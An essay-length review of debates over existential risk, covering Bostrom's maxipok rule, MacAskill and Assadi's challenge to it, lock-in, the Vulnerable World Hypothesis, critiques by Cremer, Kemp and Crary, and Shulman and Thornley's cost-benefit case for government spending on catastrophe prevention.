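Beckstead had emailed the argument to Bostrom and printed his reply beneath it. Bostrom observes that we can always make a principle more likely to be correct by weakening it, until we end up with "maximize expected good", which is safe from objections but too general to be useful. A useful rule, he argues, has to take account of what the world is like.

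He also points out that his concept already includes many trajectory changes, because becoming permanently stuck in a radically worse state is an existential catastrophe. The concept is more useful if the likely futures "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad. If they vary continuously, he grants that we would need a more complicated calculation. But he thinks extinction divides futures quite sharply, and he mentions the idea that many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually approach the best possible course.

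Bostrom concedes that in some scenarios global values and the degree of coordination might vary more or less continuously, and that the value of the long-term outcome might vary with them. Beckstead answers that, unless we can be highly confident that civilisations converge, the vastness of the future alone doesn't show that reducing existential risk is the best way to improve it.

### Separating survival from quality

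In *Beyond Existential Risk* (January 2026), Will MacAskill and Guive Assadi turn Bostrom's remark about two categories of future into an explicit assumption, which they call Dichotomy. Under this assumption, possible futures cluster near zero value or near one very high value, with few in between, and nothing we do can move the future outside those clusters.

To test maxipok, they divide the effect of any action *x* into two parts. They compare *x* with a baseline action, *b*, in which you waste the time or money under your control. Px is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if you do *x*, and Pb is the same probability for the baseline. Kx is the expected value of the future if you do *x* and humanity avoids catastrophe, and Kb is the corresponding value for the baseline. If we count a future after an existential catastrophe as worth zero, the impact of *x* is

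(Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb).

The part before the plus sign is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, which they call existential impact. The rest is trajectory impact, the gain from making the future better if there is no catastrophe. The formula multiplies out to PxKx − PbKb, the expected value with the action minus the expected value without it.

Their main example is the world government from the discussion of definitions. Small terrorist groups have acquired biological weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural and moral diversity, making civilisation 5% worse at every future time. Ignoring other risks, Pb is 0.99 and Px is 1. If we set Kb at 1, then Kx is 0.95, and the impact is

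(1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04.

The world government lowers the expected value of the future by 4% of what the future would be worth if humanity survived without that government. Under maxipok, it is still the better choice because it raises the chance of an OK outcome from 99% to 100%.

The example depends on the danger lasting only one century. If the terrorist threat would otherwise continue at 1% a century for six centuries, and the government would end it permanently, humanity's chance of survival without the government would be 94.1% (0.99⁶). Nearly all of a very long future lies beyond those centuries, so accepting a sure loss of 5% would be slightly better. A longer threat would strengthen the case for the government. The example shows that maxipok can give the wrong answer, but a realistic decision of this kind would require a forecast of cumulative risk as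 well as an estimate of the political cost.

MacAskill and Assadi also state maxipok precisely enough to test it. In their version, for the decisions with the highest stakes for the long-term future, any action with a near-best overall impact also has a close to near-best existential impact. As an illustration, they suggest setting "near-best" at 90% of the maximum and "close to near-best" at 88%.

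This rule follows from Dichotomy if we can meaningfully change the chance of catastrophe and if differences within each cluster are very small compared with the gap between clusters. How small they need to be depends on how much risk we can remove. Suppose every surviving future is worth between 99% and 100% of the best one. If a project can cut existential risk by one percentage point, no improvement within that range can be worth more. But if we can cut the risk by at most 10⁻⁸, moving a surviving future from 99.5% to 99.6% is worth roughly 100,000 times as much as that cut. For the rule to hold with risk reductions as tiny as those in Bostrom's headline results, an extremely strict form of Dichotomy would have to be true.

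### Would good civilisations converge?

Bostrom suggests that a good enough civilisation will keep improving until it is close to the best possible. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity, which captures only objects that come close enough. On this view, a civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value might also be good enough to achieve 90%.

They doubt it, and ask us to imagine an immortal dictator who controls everything. He has no competitors, so evolutionary pressure can't force the society into any particular shape. He may discover what is morally right and not care, or arrange never to hear moral arguments that he suspects would change his mind. The future could then have almost any value, depending on what he happens to want. Less extreme societies could also fail to work out what is valuable, or find that earlier decisions prevent them from acting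 on it.

A better argument for convergence relies on wealth. The more people spend on themselves, the less they gain from spending more, but someone who wants to do good can always do more good with more money. Economists can represent such a person's utility as *f*(*x*) + *g*(*y*), where *x* is spending on oneself, *y* is spending on moral aims, *f* flattens out and *g* rises steadily.

For example, let *f*(*x*) be the natural logarithm of *x* and *g*(*y*) be *y*/1,000. This person will spend only the first 1,000 units of money on herself, because each further unit adds more to her utility if she spends it on moral aims. With 1,000 units she gives nothing, but with a million she gives away 99.9%. In an enormously rich future, even people with weak moral motives might devote almost everything to doing good.

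MacAskill and Assadi reply that the argument implies only that people will spend most of the money on desires that never level off, and these need not be good ones. Somebody might want to live as long as possible, or to own as many star systems as possible. If many people each want to be the richest person alive, they can compete without limit, even though each would be satisfied once they were the richest. People who do want to do good may be wrong about what is good and, for example, build endless temples to their god.

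One commenter on the paper suggested that people who want to do whatever is right, rather than promote a particular cause, would share evidence and come to similar views. That could make futures resemble one another, even if everyone converged on a mistake. This would support Dichotomy, but the argument doesn't apply to people whose basic aims differ. If I want to help chickens for their own sake and you want to help cows for theirs, we can agree on all the facts and still want different things.

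### Is there a limit to how good the future can be?

Futures might also cluster if value has an upper limit that is easy to approach. Any civilisation that survived and went reasonably well would then be nearly as good as possible. As with fanaticism, it matters where the limit lies. MacAskill and Assadi point out that it must be low enough for most surviving civilisations to come close to it, but high enough that the world isn't close to it already. If the world were already close, survival wouldn't add enough value to make the long-term future so important.

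They add that a limit may make no practical difference. If it applies to the value of the whole universe, and alien civilisations have already contributed a great deal, humanity can change the total only slightly. Over such a small range, a curve that gradually flattens is almost a straight line. Someone who believes in the limit should therefore act much like someone who doesn't, though with more concern for losses than for gains. Both will have as much reason to care whether humanity achieves 50% or 100% of its potential.

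Bad futures create a more serious difficulty. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a future in which the resources of the whole solar system support beings who live very long lives of excruciating suffering. A new technology would either end civilisation painlessly before this begins or make the number of sufferers ten times larger. They find it fairly plausible that ten times as many sufferers is ten times as bad. On that assumption, using the technology is right only if the chance of the larger hell is below 10%. (The paper attaches the 10% to the painless ending, which must be a slip.)

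If badness grows with numbers while goodness soon reaches its limit, a universe that used all of the roughly 10²² star systems within reach to produce suffering could be more than 10²² times as bad as a comfortable utopia is good. Any chance of that universe above one in 10²² would then give human survival a negative expected value, which would be an argument for extinction rather than maxipok.

The calculation uses a minute probability of an enormous outcome, and many people adopt a limit on value to keep such probabilities from determining their decisions. To avoid the calculation's conclusion, they would need to limit badness too, or ignore minute chances on some other ground. The commenter who expected moral views to converge also thought that miserable lives would be rare in a future where people could end their own, except where someone created suffering deliberately as a threat. But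 this option wouldn't protect beings who lack the means or the understanding to use it. Whether or not survival is bad on balance, the possible terrible futures vary too widely for outcomes to fall into two clusters.

### Are the best uses of resources far better than the rest?

The remaining defence of Dichotomy applies even if civilisations differ and value has no low upper limit. On this defence, the best use of matter and energy produces so much more value than any other likely use that every other future is close to worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi call the hypothetical best product "valorium". If pleasure is all that matters, valorium is whatever produces the most pleasure per joule.

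They first reject an argument for this claim based on the fact that almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless. Future people won't choose arrangements at random, just as General Motors doesn't put metal together at random when it makes cars. They say the best uses of resources must instead be compared with other *likely* uses, and must be more than 1,000 times as valuable for the claim to hold.

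Some people report experiences vastly better than the rest of their lives. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up all the rest of life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky said something similar about the moments before his epileptic seizures. In a preliminary survey, more than half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense, though a ratio of two is far below 1,000.

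There is also evidence against such extremes. Our sensations of light, sound and weight rise roughly with the logarithm of the stimulus, so each doubling adds about the same amount. Pleasant feelings may follow a similar pattern. MacAskill and Assadi reply that this pattern might apply within one kind of experience but not between kinds. For example, holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, while holding one baby is many times better than eating ice cream.

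MacAskill and Assadi also ask readers to choose between ten years as good as the best moments of their lives and three days of the best possible experience, followed by a neutral existence for the rest of the ten years. Three days is a little under a thousandth of ten years. They think the ten good years seem better. Anyone who agrees doesn't believe that the best possible experience is more than 1,000 times better than the best they have known. But we may be unable to imagine how good that experience would be. Evolution would favour making pain much stronger than joy, because an animal can lose its whole future in a few minutes but can't gain as much in that time. Minds without this history might have joys as intense as our worst pains. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic.

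Bostrom's own estimates support the claim more than these experiments do. He estimates that the reachable stars could support 10³² biological lives or 10⁵² lives on computers. If the two kinds of life are equally good, a universe full of happy biological people would have only 10⁻²⁰ of the value the same stars could have produced.

That would save Dichotomy, but a peaceful, flourishing civilisation of biological people across billions of galaxies would then count as a flawed realisation, so an "OK outcome" would exclude nearly every future people have in mind when they hope humanity survives. Following maxipok would then mostly mean working on what future people value and how they choose to live, because preventing extinction would usually lead to a future of negligible relative value.

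### Dividing the stars

Even if the best uses of resources are that much better, different groups might control different parts of space. One might produce valorium while its neighbours built palaces or temples. The total value would then depend on how much space each group controlled, and could lie anywhere between almost nothing and the maximum. Individuals might also divide their own wealth between moral and selfish ends. MacAskill and Assadi see such divisions as a general reason to reject Dichotomy, and it is their best one.

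Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe, after which groups with the best values will control 30% of all resources and the rest will produce almost nothing of value. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point gains 0.01 × 0.30, or 0.3% of the best possible future. Increasing the good groups' share from 30% to 31% gains 0.80 × 0.01, or 0.8%. The increase in share is therefore worth more than twice as much as the reduction in risk, though the example doesn't show which is easier to achieve.

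The same commenter objected that division might support Dichotomy instead. If space were split among a vast number of groups, their differences would average out, and the total value would be about the same in most futures that reached that stage. We should then concentrate on surviving until the division. The objection works if the groups' values vary independently, but not for anything that affects them all, such as the rules for claiming territory or a moral view that most settlers share when they leave. Decisions made before the division could therefore still change the average.

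### If we are unsure about Dichotomy

MacAskill and Assadi think uncertainty also counts against Dichotomy. If you give some credence to a theory on which futures form two clusters and some to one on which they are spread out, your overall expectation includes a range of futures in the middle.

However, the best futures might be far more valuable if Dichotomy is true, and that possibility would then dominate the average. This could happen if we compare moral theories by fixing the value of something ordinary, such as a stubbed toe, and on one theory the best uses of resources are 1,000 times better than the rest. But a theory with a ratio of 100,000 would dominate that one, and a theory with a ratio of ten billion would dominate both, unless our confidence in the theories fell as fast as the ratios grew. MacAskill and Assadi object that the most extreme theory would again determine everything.

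Maxipok can still give the right answer when we are unsure about Dichotomy. Suppose that, in the world government case, civilisation has a probability *c* of eventually removing the harmful restrictions and recovering almost all of the lost value. The expected permanent loss is then 5% × (1 − *c*). Preventing a 1% risk of extinction is worth more than this if *c* is above 80%. Someone who is 90% confident of recovery should therefore accept the government, for an expected gain of half a percentage point.

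To reject maxipok in a particular case, we need a reason to think that the trajectory impact is large enough to matter, even after allowing for the chance that it will disappear. Uncertainty about Dichotomy doesn't give us that reason by itself.

### Could anything short of catastrophe last?

Someone might defend maxipok without Dichotomy by arguing that the effects of wars, dictatorships and moral revolutions all fade eventually, so only catastrophes permanently change the future. MacAskill and Assadi reply that, if so, only the end of civilisation is permanent, and we should try to maximise civilisation's chance of survival instead. This rule would give us no reason to prevent AI systems from killing every human being if they carried on the civilisation we began, because that civilisation would survive. Bostrom might count that outcome as an existential catastrophe.

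They also think smaller changes could last. They define lock-in as civilisation entering, or starting to move towards, a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. They judge lock-in to be at least as likely as extinction this century, though this estimate doesn't come from a model. They see two main ways it could happen.

One way is through artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. Human rulers die, and their successors want different things. An AI system that enforced a constitution could copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places and check its current goals against the original version, so it could in principle keep enforcing the same constitution for as long as civilisation existed.

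The other is the division of space. A group that held a star system might defend it successfully against a much richer attacker. The attacker would have to cross light years and hit precise targets, while the defenders could hide behind dust clouds or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. Whoever settled a system first might therefore keep it, and their values and form of government might last there.

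Lock-in could also begin long before either technology existed. A dictator who seizes power for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty and develop AGI within them, which would make a seemingly temporary dictatorship permanent.

The mechanism for AGI is plausible, but backups protect only the original instructions. A constitution that lasted for millions of years would have to cover situations its drafters never imagined. The system enforcing it would have to interpret words like "person" and "freedom" in light of new discoveries, so its rulings might drift even if its goals never changed.

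The value of an improvement depends as much on how long it lasts as on its size. If a reform makes civilisation 5% better for 1,000 centuries and then fades, it adds only five millionths to the value of an Earth-bound future of ten million centuries. Reducing existential risk by 0.0005 percentage points would do as much good, provided the rest of that future was secure. So 100,000 years of better government, though an astonishing success by historical standards, could still be a minor consideration. To compete with large reductions in existential risk, a trajectory change usually has to last for a substantial part of the future.

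MacAskill and Assadi suggest both delaying lock-in and improving what gets locked in. Governments could agree to limit the computing power used for AI, temporarily ban claims on resources in space, or write treaties that expire unless renewed. They could also keep any single country or company from dominating AGI, and encourage wide moral discussion before making permanent decisions about the rights of digital minds. MacAskill and Assadi would widen the focus from existential risk alone to "grand challenges", events in which people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Reducing existential risk would remain one of the priorities.

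### Can a rule of thumb be false?

*Against Maxipok*, a short summary by Forethought, which published the paper, discusses what follows "if Maxipok is false". Cotton-Barratt, in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, calls this a type error. He argues that a heuristic will sometimes give the wrong answer, so we should judge it by how often it gives good ones, compared with other heuristics the same people might use. "Strong maxipok", the claim that nearly everyone trying to do the most good impartially should adopt maxipok as a guiding principle, could be false. He rejects that claim, and had argued against it even while roughly accepting Dichotomy, because other heuristics might work better.

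Cotton-Barratt grants that the full paper openly replaces Bostrom's rule with a more precise one. But he thinks the new rule is much stronger than the original, and says he might not have endorsed it even when he generally accepted maxipok. Defending it requires an equally strong version of Dichotomy. He finds that version implausible from the start and doubts that Bostrom would have accepted it in 2013.

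The criticism reads Bostrom fairly, since he allowed for exceptions in his paper and for continuous variation in his reply to Beckstead. But it is still reasonable to test the strong form of maxipok, because it influences decisions. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that people use it, and Bostrom's description of existential risk as "a dominant consideration" encourages them to.

Cotton-Barratt also points out that finding some better actions doesn't establish a better rule. MacAskill and Assadi describe cases in which maxipok fails and suggest alternative projects, but they don't show that people who look for trajectory changes will do more good on average than people who follow maxipok. Their threshold of 0.1% can be used to identify important decisions, but not to choose between the options. On the evidence they give, maxipok is an incomplete guide, but nobody has yet shown that another general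 guide is better.

Another commenter thought maxipok would be easier for rival countries to agree on. The United States, China and Russia might all promise not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values should shape the future. This is a practical advantage even if the rule leaves out something important. The advantage shrinks once permanent stagnation and flawed realisations count as catastrophes, because the rivals may disagree about those too.

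A reader of Forethought's summary objected instead that maxipok is useless when we don't know how to reduce existential risk. For example, some people think we should slow down AI development, while others think careful developers should press on so that they succeed before reckless ones do. This uncertainty limits how much guidance maxipok can give, but it isn't a reason to prefer a rival rule, because it affects any rule that judges actions by their results, including the advice to improve lock-in.

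### How much is left to dispute?

Bostrom already counts permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe if it wastes most of humanity's potential, which removes much of the disagreement between maxipok and the broader approach. Both give strong reasons to prevent an AGI from locking in terrible values, and to prevent laws that permanently deny rights to digital minds who suffer in vast numbers.

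Cotton-Barratt uses this to propose a weaker form of Dichotomy. He suggests that most lock-ins that have predictable long-term effects and take us away from the best outcomes would make the future less than 10% as good as it would be without them. Most bad lock-ins would then be existential catastrophes. He accepts some exceptions, such as a universe divided equally between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't. If he is right about most cases, maxipok will still be a good guide to many decisions.

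The world government shows where the two approaches continue to differ. Before we count the extinction risk it removes, its restrictions have an expected cost of 5% of the future's value, but that cost could arise in several ways:

| Effect of the world government | Expected loss | Maxipok | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain to cost 5% of future value | 5% | Accept | Reject |
| 10% chance of costing half of future value | 5% | Depends on whether losing half is a catastrophe | Reject |
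| 5% chance of costing all future value | 5% | Reject | Reject |

In the last row, the government removes a 1% risk of extinction but creates a 5% risk of another existential catastrophe, so a follower of maxipok would oppose it too. Real authoritarian governments seem likely to carry some risk of this kind. Maxipok is clearly the wrong rule only when the loss is permanent, fairly certain and moderate.

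Counting smaller losses as catastrophes would only partly close the gap. If losing 5% of the future's value were enough, following maxipok would mean rejecting the government in every row. But it would also mean choosing a 9% chance of extinction over a 10% chance of losing 5%, because both losses would count as equally bad. Any single threshold leaves out differences between outcomes on the same side of it. The only complete remedy is to count every loss in proportion to its size, which means going back to expected value and giving up the simplicity that made maxipok useful.

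Maxipok's simplicity does little harm when a donor is choosing between two programmes against engineered pandemics, because neither programme is likely to have much effect on how good a surviving civilisation would be. It would do far more harm in negotiations over who may claim other star systems. The delegates could agree on a division that wasted a third of everything within reach, and under maxipok that would count as no worse than wasting nothing.

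## What does the argument ask of governments, and what are its dangers?

Maxipok is a rule for altruists, but Bostrom published it in a policy journal and began the paper with a list of implications for policymakers. One is that there is a moral case for ranking existential risk reduction above every other global public good. His practical requests are more modest. Governments can already guard against a few small risks, such as asteroids, and build up reserves for surviving many kinds of disaster. He thinks it matters more to develop the foresight and coordination that larger dangers will require later this century. For now, the most cost-effective step may be funding research.

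### Why Bostrom expects too little protection

A public good benefits people whether or not they pay for it, and one person's use of it leaves no less for others. Markets tend to supply too little of such goods. Safety from extinction is a public good for the whole world, so a country that pays for it receives only a small part of the benefit.

Most of the beneficiaries also haven't been born, so even a world state would capture only a small fraction of the value of reducing existential risk. The eight billion people alive today are less than a millionth of the 10¹⁶ future lives in the Earth-bound estimate. Bostrom imagines that future people would gladly pay us astronomical sums for slightly more effort to reduce the risk, but they have no way to make the deal.

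Many states would also have to act together against some dangers. A single defector could undo an agreement to stop an arms race or to abandon a dangerous line of research. Bostrom adds that some future threats might require every state to monitor each significant group or individual in its territory.

Bostrom illustrates the subject's neglect with an August 2012 search of Scopus, a database of academic papers, in which "human extinction" produced fewer results than "dung beetle", "Star Trek" or "zinc oxalate". *Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction?* repeated the comparison on Google Scholar in February 2019. It found 1,830 results since 2018 for dung beetles and 449 for human extinction, or 940 with "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" added to the search.

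Such counts are a poor measure of effort. A paper on vaccines or missile warning systems may help prevent a catastrophe without containing any of those phrases, and Bostrom acknowledges in a note that a great deal of research bears on particular existential risks. Governments probably also spend far more on preventing extinction than on studying dung beetles. Still, the counts suggest that few academics were studying existential risk as a whole.

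Psychology is another barrier. Our feelings don't grow in proportion to the number of people at stake, a failing known as scope insensitivity. Bostrom quotes Yudkowsky's observation that people who would never dream of hurting a child may respond to talk of extinction by wondering whether humanity deserves to survive. Because nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe afterwards, governments would also have to act against hypothetical dangers and get their precautions right the first time, which few institutions can do consistently.

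Bostrom also sees some grounds for hope. The concept of existential risk was still new in 2013, and political units have been growing for thousands of years, from bands of hunter-gatherers to alliances of states. Surviving a large disaster might also make people take the danger seriously, though he calls this the worst possible way to learn.

### A sustainable path

Bostrom thinks humanity should for now aim for a sustainable trajectory, rather than a state that we could keep up for a long time, which is what people often mean by sustainability. He compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air. The rocket could have stayed on the launch pad for years, and it could drift through space for much longer, but it can't stay where it is. Getting onto a sustainable trajectory may mean becoming less sustainable for a while.

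Bostrom compares humanity's development to a rocket's flight. Humanity needs more technology, insight and coordination in the end, but the shortest route to them may not be the safest. He admits that the comparison fails in one respect, because engineers can calculate how fast a rocket should burn its fuel, whereas nobody knows how to minimise existential risk.

The launch pad may be more attractive than Bostrom suggests. A society without dangerous technology would face mainly natural hazards, which correspond to the wind and weather that eventually destroy a parked rocket. On Ord's estimate of natural risk, humanity would survive for about a million years on average. Returning to the launch pad would be difficult, because people everywhere would have to give up dangerous knowledge and never recover it. If they succeeded, Bostrom would class the result as permanent stagnation.

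### The black ball

Discovering a weapon before anyone can control it is one way to take an unsafe route. In 2013 Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that is easy to make, causes extremely widespread harm and allows no effective defence. Nuclear weapons might have been a black ball if they hadn't required a rare and expensive material.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, published six years later, Bostrom imagined that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Secrecy would fail because other physicists would rediscover the method, and no government could confiscate all the glass and metal. Very few people would want to destroy a city, but the world would probably contain hundreds who did, and they could be enough to ruin civilisation. He thinks we have avoided such a discovery so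 far by luck.

Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless humanity leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that some would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. "Devastation" means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

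He describes four kinds of vulnerability:

| Vulnerability | Example | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals can easily cause mass destruction | Home-made nuclear weapons | Policing that stops nearly every attempt |
| Powerful states have a strong incentive to attack | A first strike that prevents retaliation | Global governance |
| Many people each do a little damage | Much worse global warming | Global governance, with enforcement by each state |
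| A technology has a hidden danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Greater caution, though this may not be enough |

Making people less violent would do little to reduce the risk from home-made weapons. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to use them would lower the risk by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. Suppose that 100,000 people are willing to attack, and that the number needed is between one and 100,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the number of attackers would then prevent devastation only if it takes more than 50,000 of them, and the chance of that is about 6%.

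Bostrom also rejects a general halt to invention, which he thinks is unrealistic and would be an existential catastrophe. He favours slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. For example, a few closely supervised companies could make DNA to order, so nobody else would need a machine to make it. But measures like this cover only some dangers, and perhaps only temporarily.

Bostrom concludes that only very effective policing and strong global governance would give general protection. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings, and officers intervene if someone appears to be preparing an attack. He calculates that at $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1% of world output. It would take many years to build, but a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond,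 so governments might have to build it in advance and leave most of it unused. He accepts that this "turnkey totalitarianism" would itself be a risk. He gives no overall verdict, and says almost nothing about the drawbacks because he considers them well known.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he says he has not yet seen data showing that small groups can do increasing damage. He also worries that planning around unlikely but extreme cases leads to bad policy, just as lawyers say that extreme cases make bad law.

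Bostrom's two papers also use different standards. Humanity could probably recover from a disaster that killed 15% of its people, but a surveillance state that nobody could ever overthrow would be an existential catastrophe. If a surveillance system would prevent a 20% chance of devastation but create a 1% chance of permanent tyranny, a government concerned only with people alive today might accept it. A follower of maxipok would have to reject it unless the devastation had at least a one-in-20 chance of permanently ruining humanity's prospects.

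### Fear as a political tool

Bostrom warns more generally in the 2013 paper that people could use speculative risks as an excuse for aggression, for costly and possibly oppressive security bureaucracies, or for restricting the civil liberties that "keep societies free and sane". This could easily increase existential risk overall.

In a note, Bostrom suggests keeping total public fear roughly constant, so that as people worried more about existential risk, they would worry less about smaller disasters, such as a terrorist attack that kills a few thousand. This might restrain security agencies, but it wouldn't help anyone tell an honest warning from a self-serving one. Bostrom's arithmetic makes telling them apart harder, because if a 10⁻⁸ reduction in risk is worth 100 million lives, an official can defend almost any measure by claiming a minute chance that it will help.

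### Who decides which risks to take?

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) trace such dangers to the field's founding ideas. Both worked in the field when they posted the first version in December 2021, Cremer at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge.

They call the approach of Bostrom and his successors "techno-utopian". They say it combines the total view with the beliefs that technologically enhanced "posthumans" could have much more valuable lives than ours, and that we have an overwhelming duty to make such a future possible. They object that it puts extinction in a nuclear war in the same category as a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress.

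This account of Bostrom's classification is accurate, and he says that the four classes are comparably serious. But Cremer and Kemp go too far when they write that anything short of fully exploiting all available matter counts as failure, because a flawed realisation must waste most of the possible value and stagnation must be permanent. Bostrom's argument could therefore support a moratorium on dangerous AI research, which Cremer and Kemp criticise Ord for not recommending.

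Cremer and Kemp's main concern is that a small and unusual group is making choices for everyone. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the view that we should judge actions by their results. In a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association, 90% of the 760 respondents were men. Much of the field's money comes from very rich donors. Cremer and Kemp grant that an unrepresentative view can still be correct. But people with different values will accept different risks, and some will be appalled by a surveillance system that others favour. Cremer and Kemp therefore want researchers to study the likelihood of extinction separately from the question of which futures are good, and they want the public to help decide which risks to take.

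They describe the 2019 paper as arguing that extreme surveillance is needed, without mentioning that Bostrom declines to give an overall verdict. Still, he develops the case in favour at length and hardly examines the case against. Separating forecasts from values would make the forecasts clearer, but somebody must still decide how bad a permanent tyranny or a permanent halt would be. Future people can't vote on these questions, a limitation that follows from Bostrom's point about public goods. Present voters may not give future people much weight, judging by how low Americans ranked extinction risk in the survey by Coleman and colleagues.

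### Present lives and present injustice

Émile Torres, who criticised Bostrom's definitions in 2015, raises the more alarming possibility that preventing extinction, if important enough, might justify almost any means, including steps that lead to the deaths of millions of people in the near future. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Alice Crary credits Torres with drawing attention to this possibility in the 2021 essay *Against Longtermism*.

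By Bostrom's arithmetic, a policy that killed a million people but reduced existential risk by 10⁻⁸ would produce a net gain of 99 million lives on the Earth-bound estimate. Bostrom does not propose such a policy. He compares reducing risk with *saving* lives, and he says there are other moral ends besides preventing existential catastrophe. Someone can therefore follow maxipok and still hold that governments must not kill innocent people for the greater good.

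Another possible reply is that mass killing would destroy trust and provoke wars, and so increase existential risk. This is a weaker safeguard than a firm moral limit, because a frightened government might predict otherwise, but Bostrom doesn't say where the moral limits are. He does imply a less violent trade-off. If even the tiniest reduction in existential risk is worth more than saving a billion lives, then reducing the risk should come first when there isn't enough money for both.

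Crary herself objects to the whole method. She argues that longtermists try to measure wellbeing from an abstract standpoint, which hides the histories and relationships that make suffering unjust. Climate change, for instance, disproportionately harms Indigenous and other groups made vulnerable by past injustice. If we ask mainly whether warming could end humanity, their losses look relatively unimportant. Crary adds that longtermists don't examine the economic arrangements that brought us to the brink of catastrophe, which makes their ideas attractive to people who grew rich under those arrangements. She also points out that environmental and anti-racist movements were fighting for a livable future long before longtermism existed.

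She is criticizing the later movement, but some of what she describes already appears in the 2013 paper, in the graph on which the Holocaust barely shows and the warning against "feel-good projects". Bostrom also sees it as a diversion when researchers concentrate on global disasters that carry little existential risk. He says little about who profits from creating dangers or who should pay to prevent them, but he hopes that the peace, environmental and human rights movements will take up the cause.

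A defender of Bostrom can reply that giving one problem priority doesn't make the others unimportant. If unjust institutions make catastrophe more likely, reforming them reduces existential risk, so his argument supports reforming them. This is a good reply, although someone who thinks mainly about dangerous technologies may never investigate those institutions. Crary's claim that longtermists' "moral math simply falls apart" is less convincing. She gives reasons to think that totals of wellbeing leave out injustice, but these don't show that the number of people who live or die is irrelevant, and a health ministry has to consider that number when it chooses between vaccines.

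### What living citizens would gain

Governments may not need Bostrom's appeal to the astronomical number of possible future lives to justify doing much more to prevent catastrophes. Shulman and Thornley reach that conclusion in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* using the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution.

They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. From Ord's estimates for the next century, they take a 10% risk from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe is

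1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%,

or about 1.85% per decade. The average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

Shulman and Thornley propose a ten-year programme that includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They calculate the benefit to Americans as follows:

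1. The reduction saves at least 181,500 American lives in expectation.
2. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, this is worth $1.27 trillion.
3. If the benefit arrives only after ten years, a discount rate of 7% a year reduces its present value to $646 billion.
4. About 80% of this, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive.

The benefit therefore exceeds the cost even if future generations are given no weight. It is more than 20 times the cost on assumptions they consider more reasonable: a reduction in risk of 0.5 percentage points, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate.

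The weakest figure is the reduction of 0.1 percentage points. They base it on a judgement that, among all the ways the world might be given our evidence, the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one case in 1,000. On their cautious assumptions, the programme breaks even if it reduces the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, a thirtieth of the risk they start from. If the true risk were only 2% a century, or about 0.2% a decade, the programme would have to eliminate nearly a third of the decade's risk to break even.

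Their case for preventing pandemics is stronger, because it also works for smaller disasters that we know can happen. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad happens about once a century, reducing the annual chance from 1% to 0.8% is worth $32 billion a year, more than their pandemic measures would cost.

These results complicate Bostrom's explanation of why governments do too little. If a country would gain more than it spent, the benefit to others can't fully explain its failure to act. The public-good problem matters more for expensive measures. Shulman and Thornley consider a $1 trillion project that reduces the risk by 0.1 percentage points. The project would be too expensive for the United States alone on their cautious figures, but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

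Cost-benefit analysis also gives the public some of the influence that Cremer and Kemp want, because agencies base the value of a life on what citizens will pay to avoid small risks of death. It does less to meet Crary's objection, since people in poorer countries can't pay as much.

Shulman and Thornley argue that longtermists should ask governments to fund every measure that passes this cost-benefit test, rather than to act on the astronomical argument. That argument could justify paying scientists to abandon slightly risky work, building sealed colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation, and cutting pensions and medical care to pay for it. Voters would reject such a policy, and Shulman and Thornley think it would reduce existential risk only a little more than one based on cost-benefit analysis.

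Unlike a count of deaths, the astronomical argument still gives a reason to put special weight on Parfit's last 1%. Suppose a refuge for 1,000 people costs $10 billion and has a one in 100 chance of saving them. It saves ten lives in expectation, worth $70 million at the cautious figure, so it fails the test badly. But if it raised humanity's chance of a long and secure future by one in a million, it would be worth ten billion lives on Bostrom's Earth-bound estimate. Shulman and Thornley suggest that longtermists try to persuade people to care more about the distant future, and that governments pay for refuges if citizens are willing to fund them.

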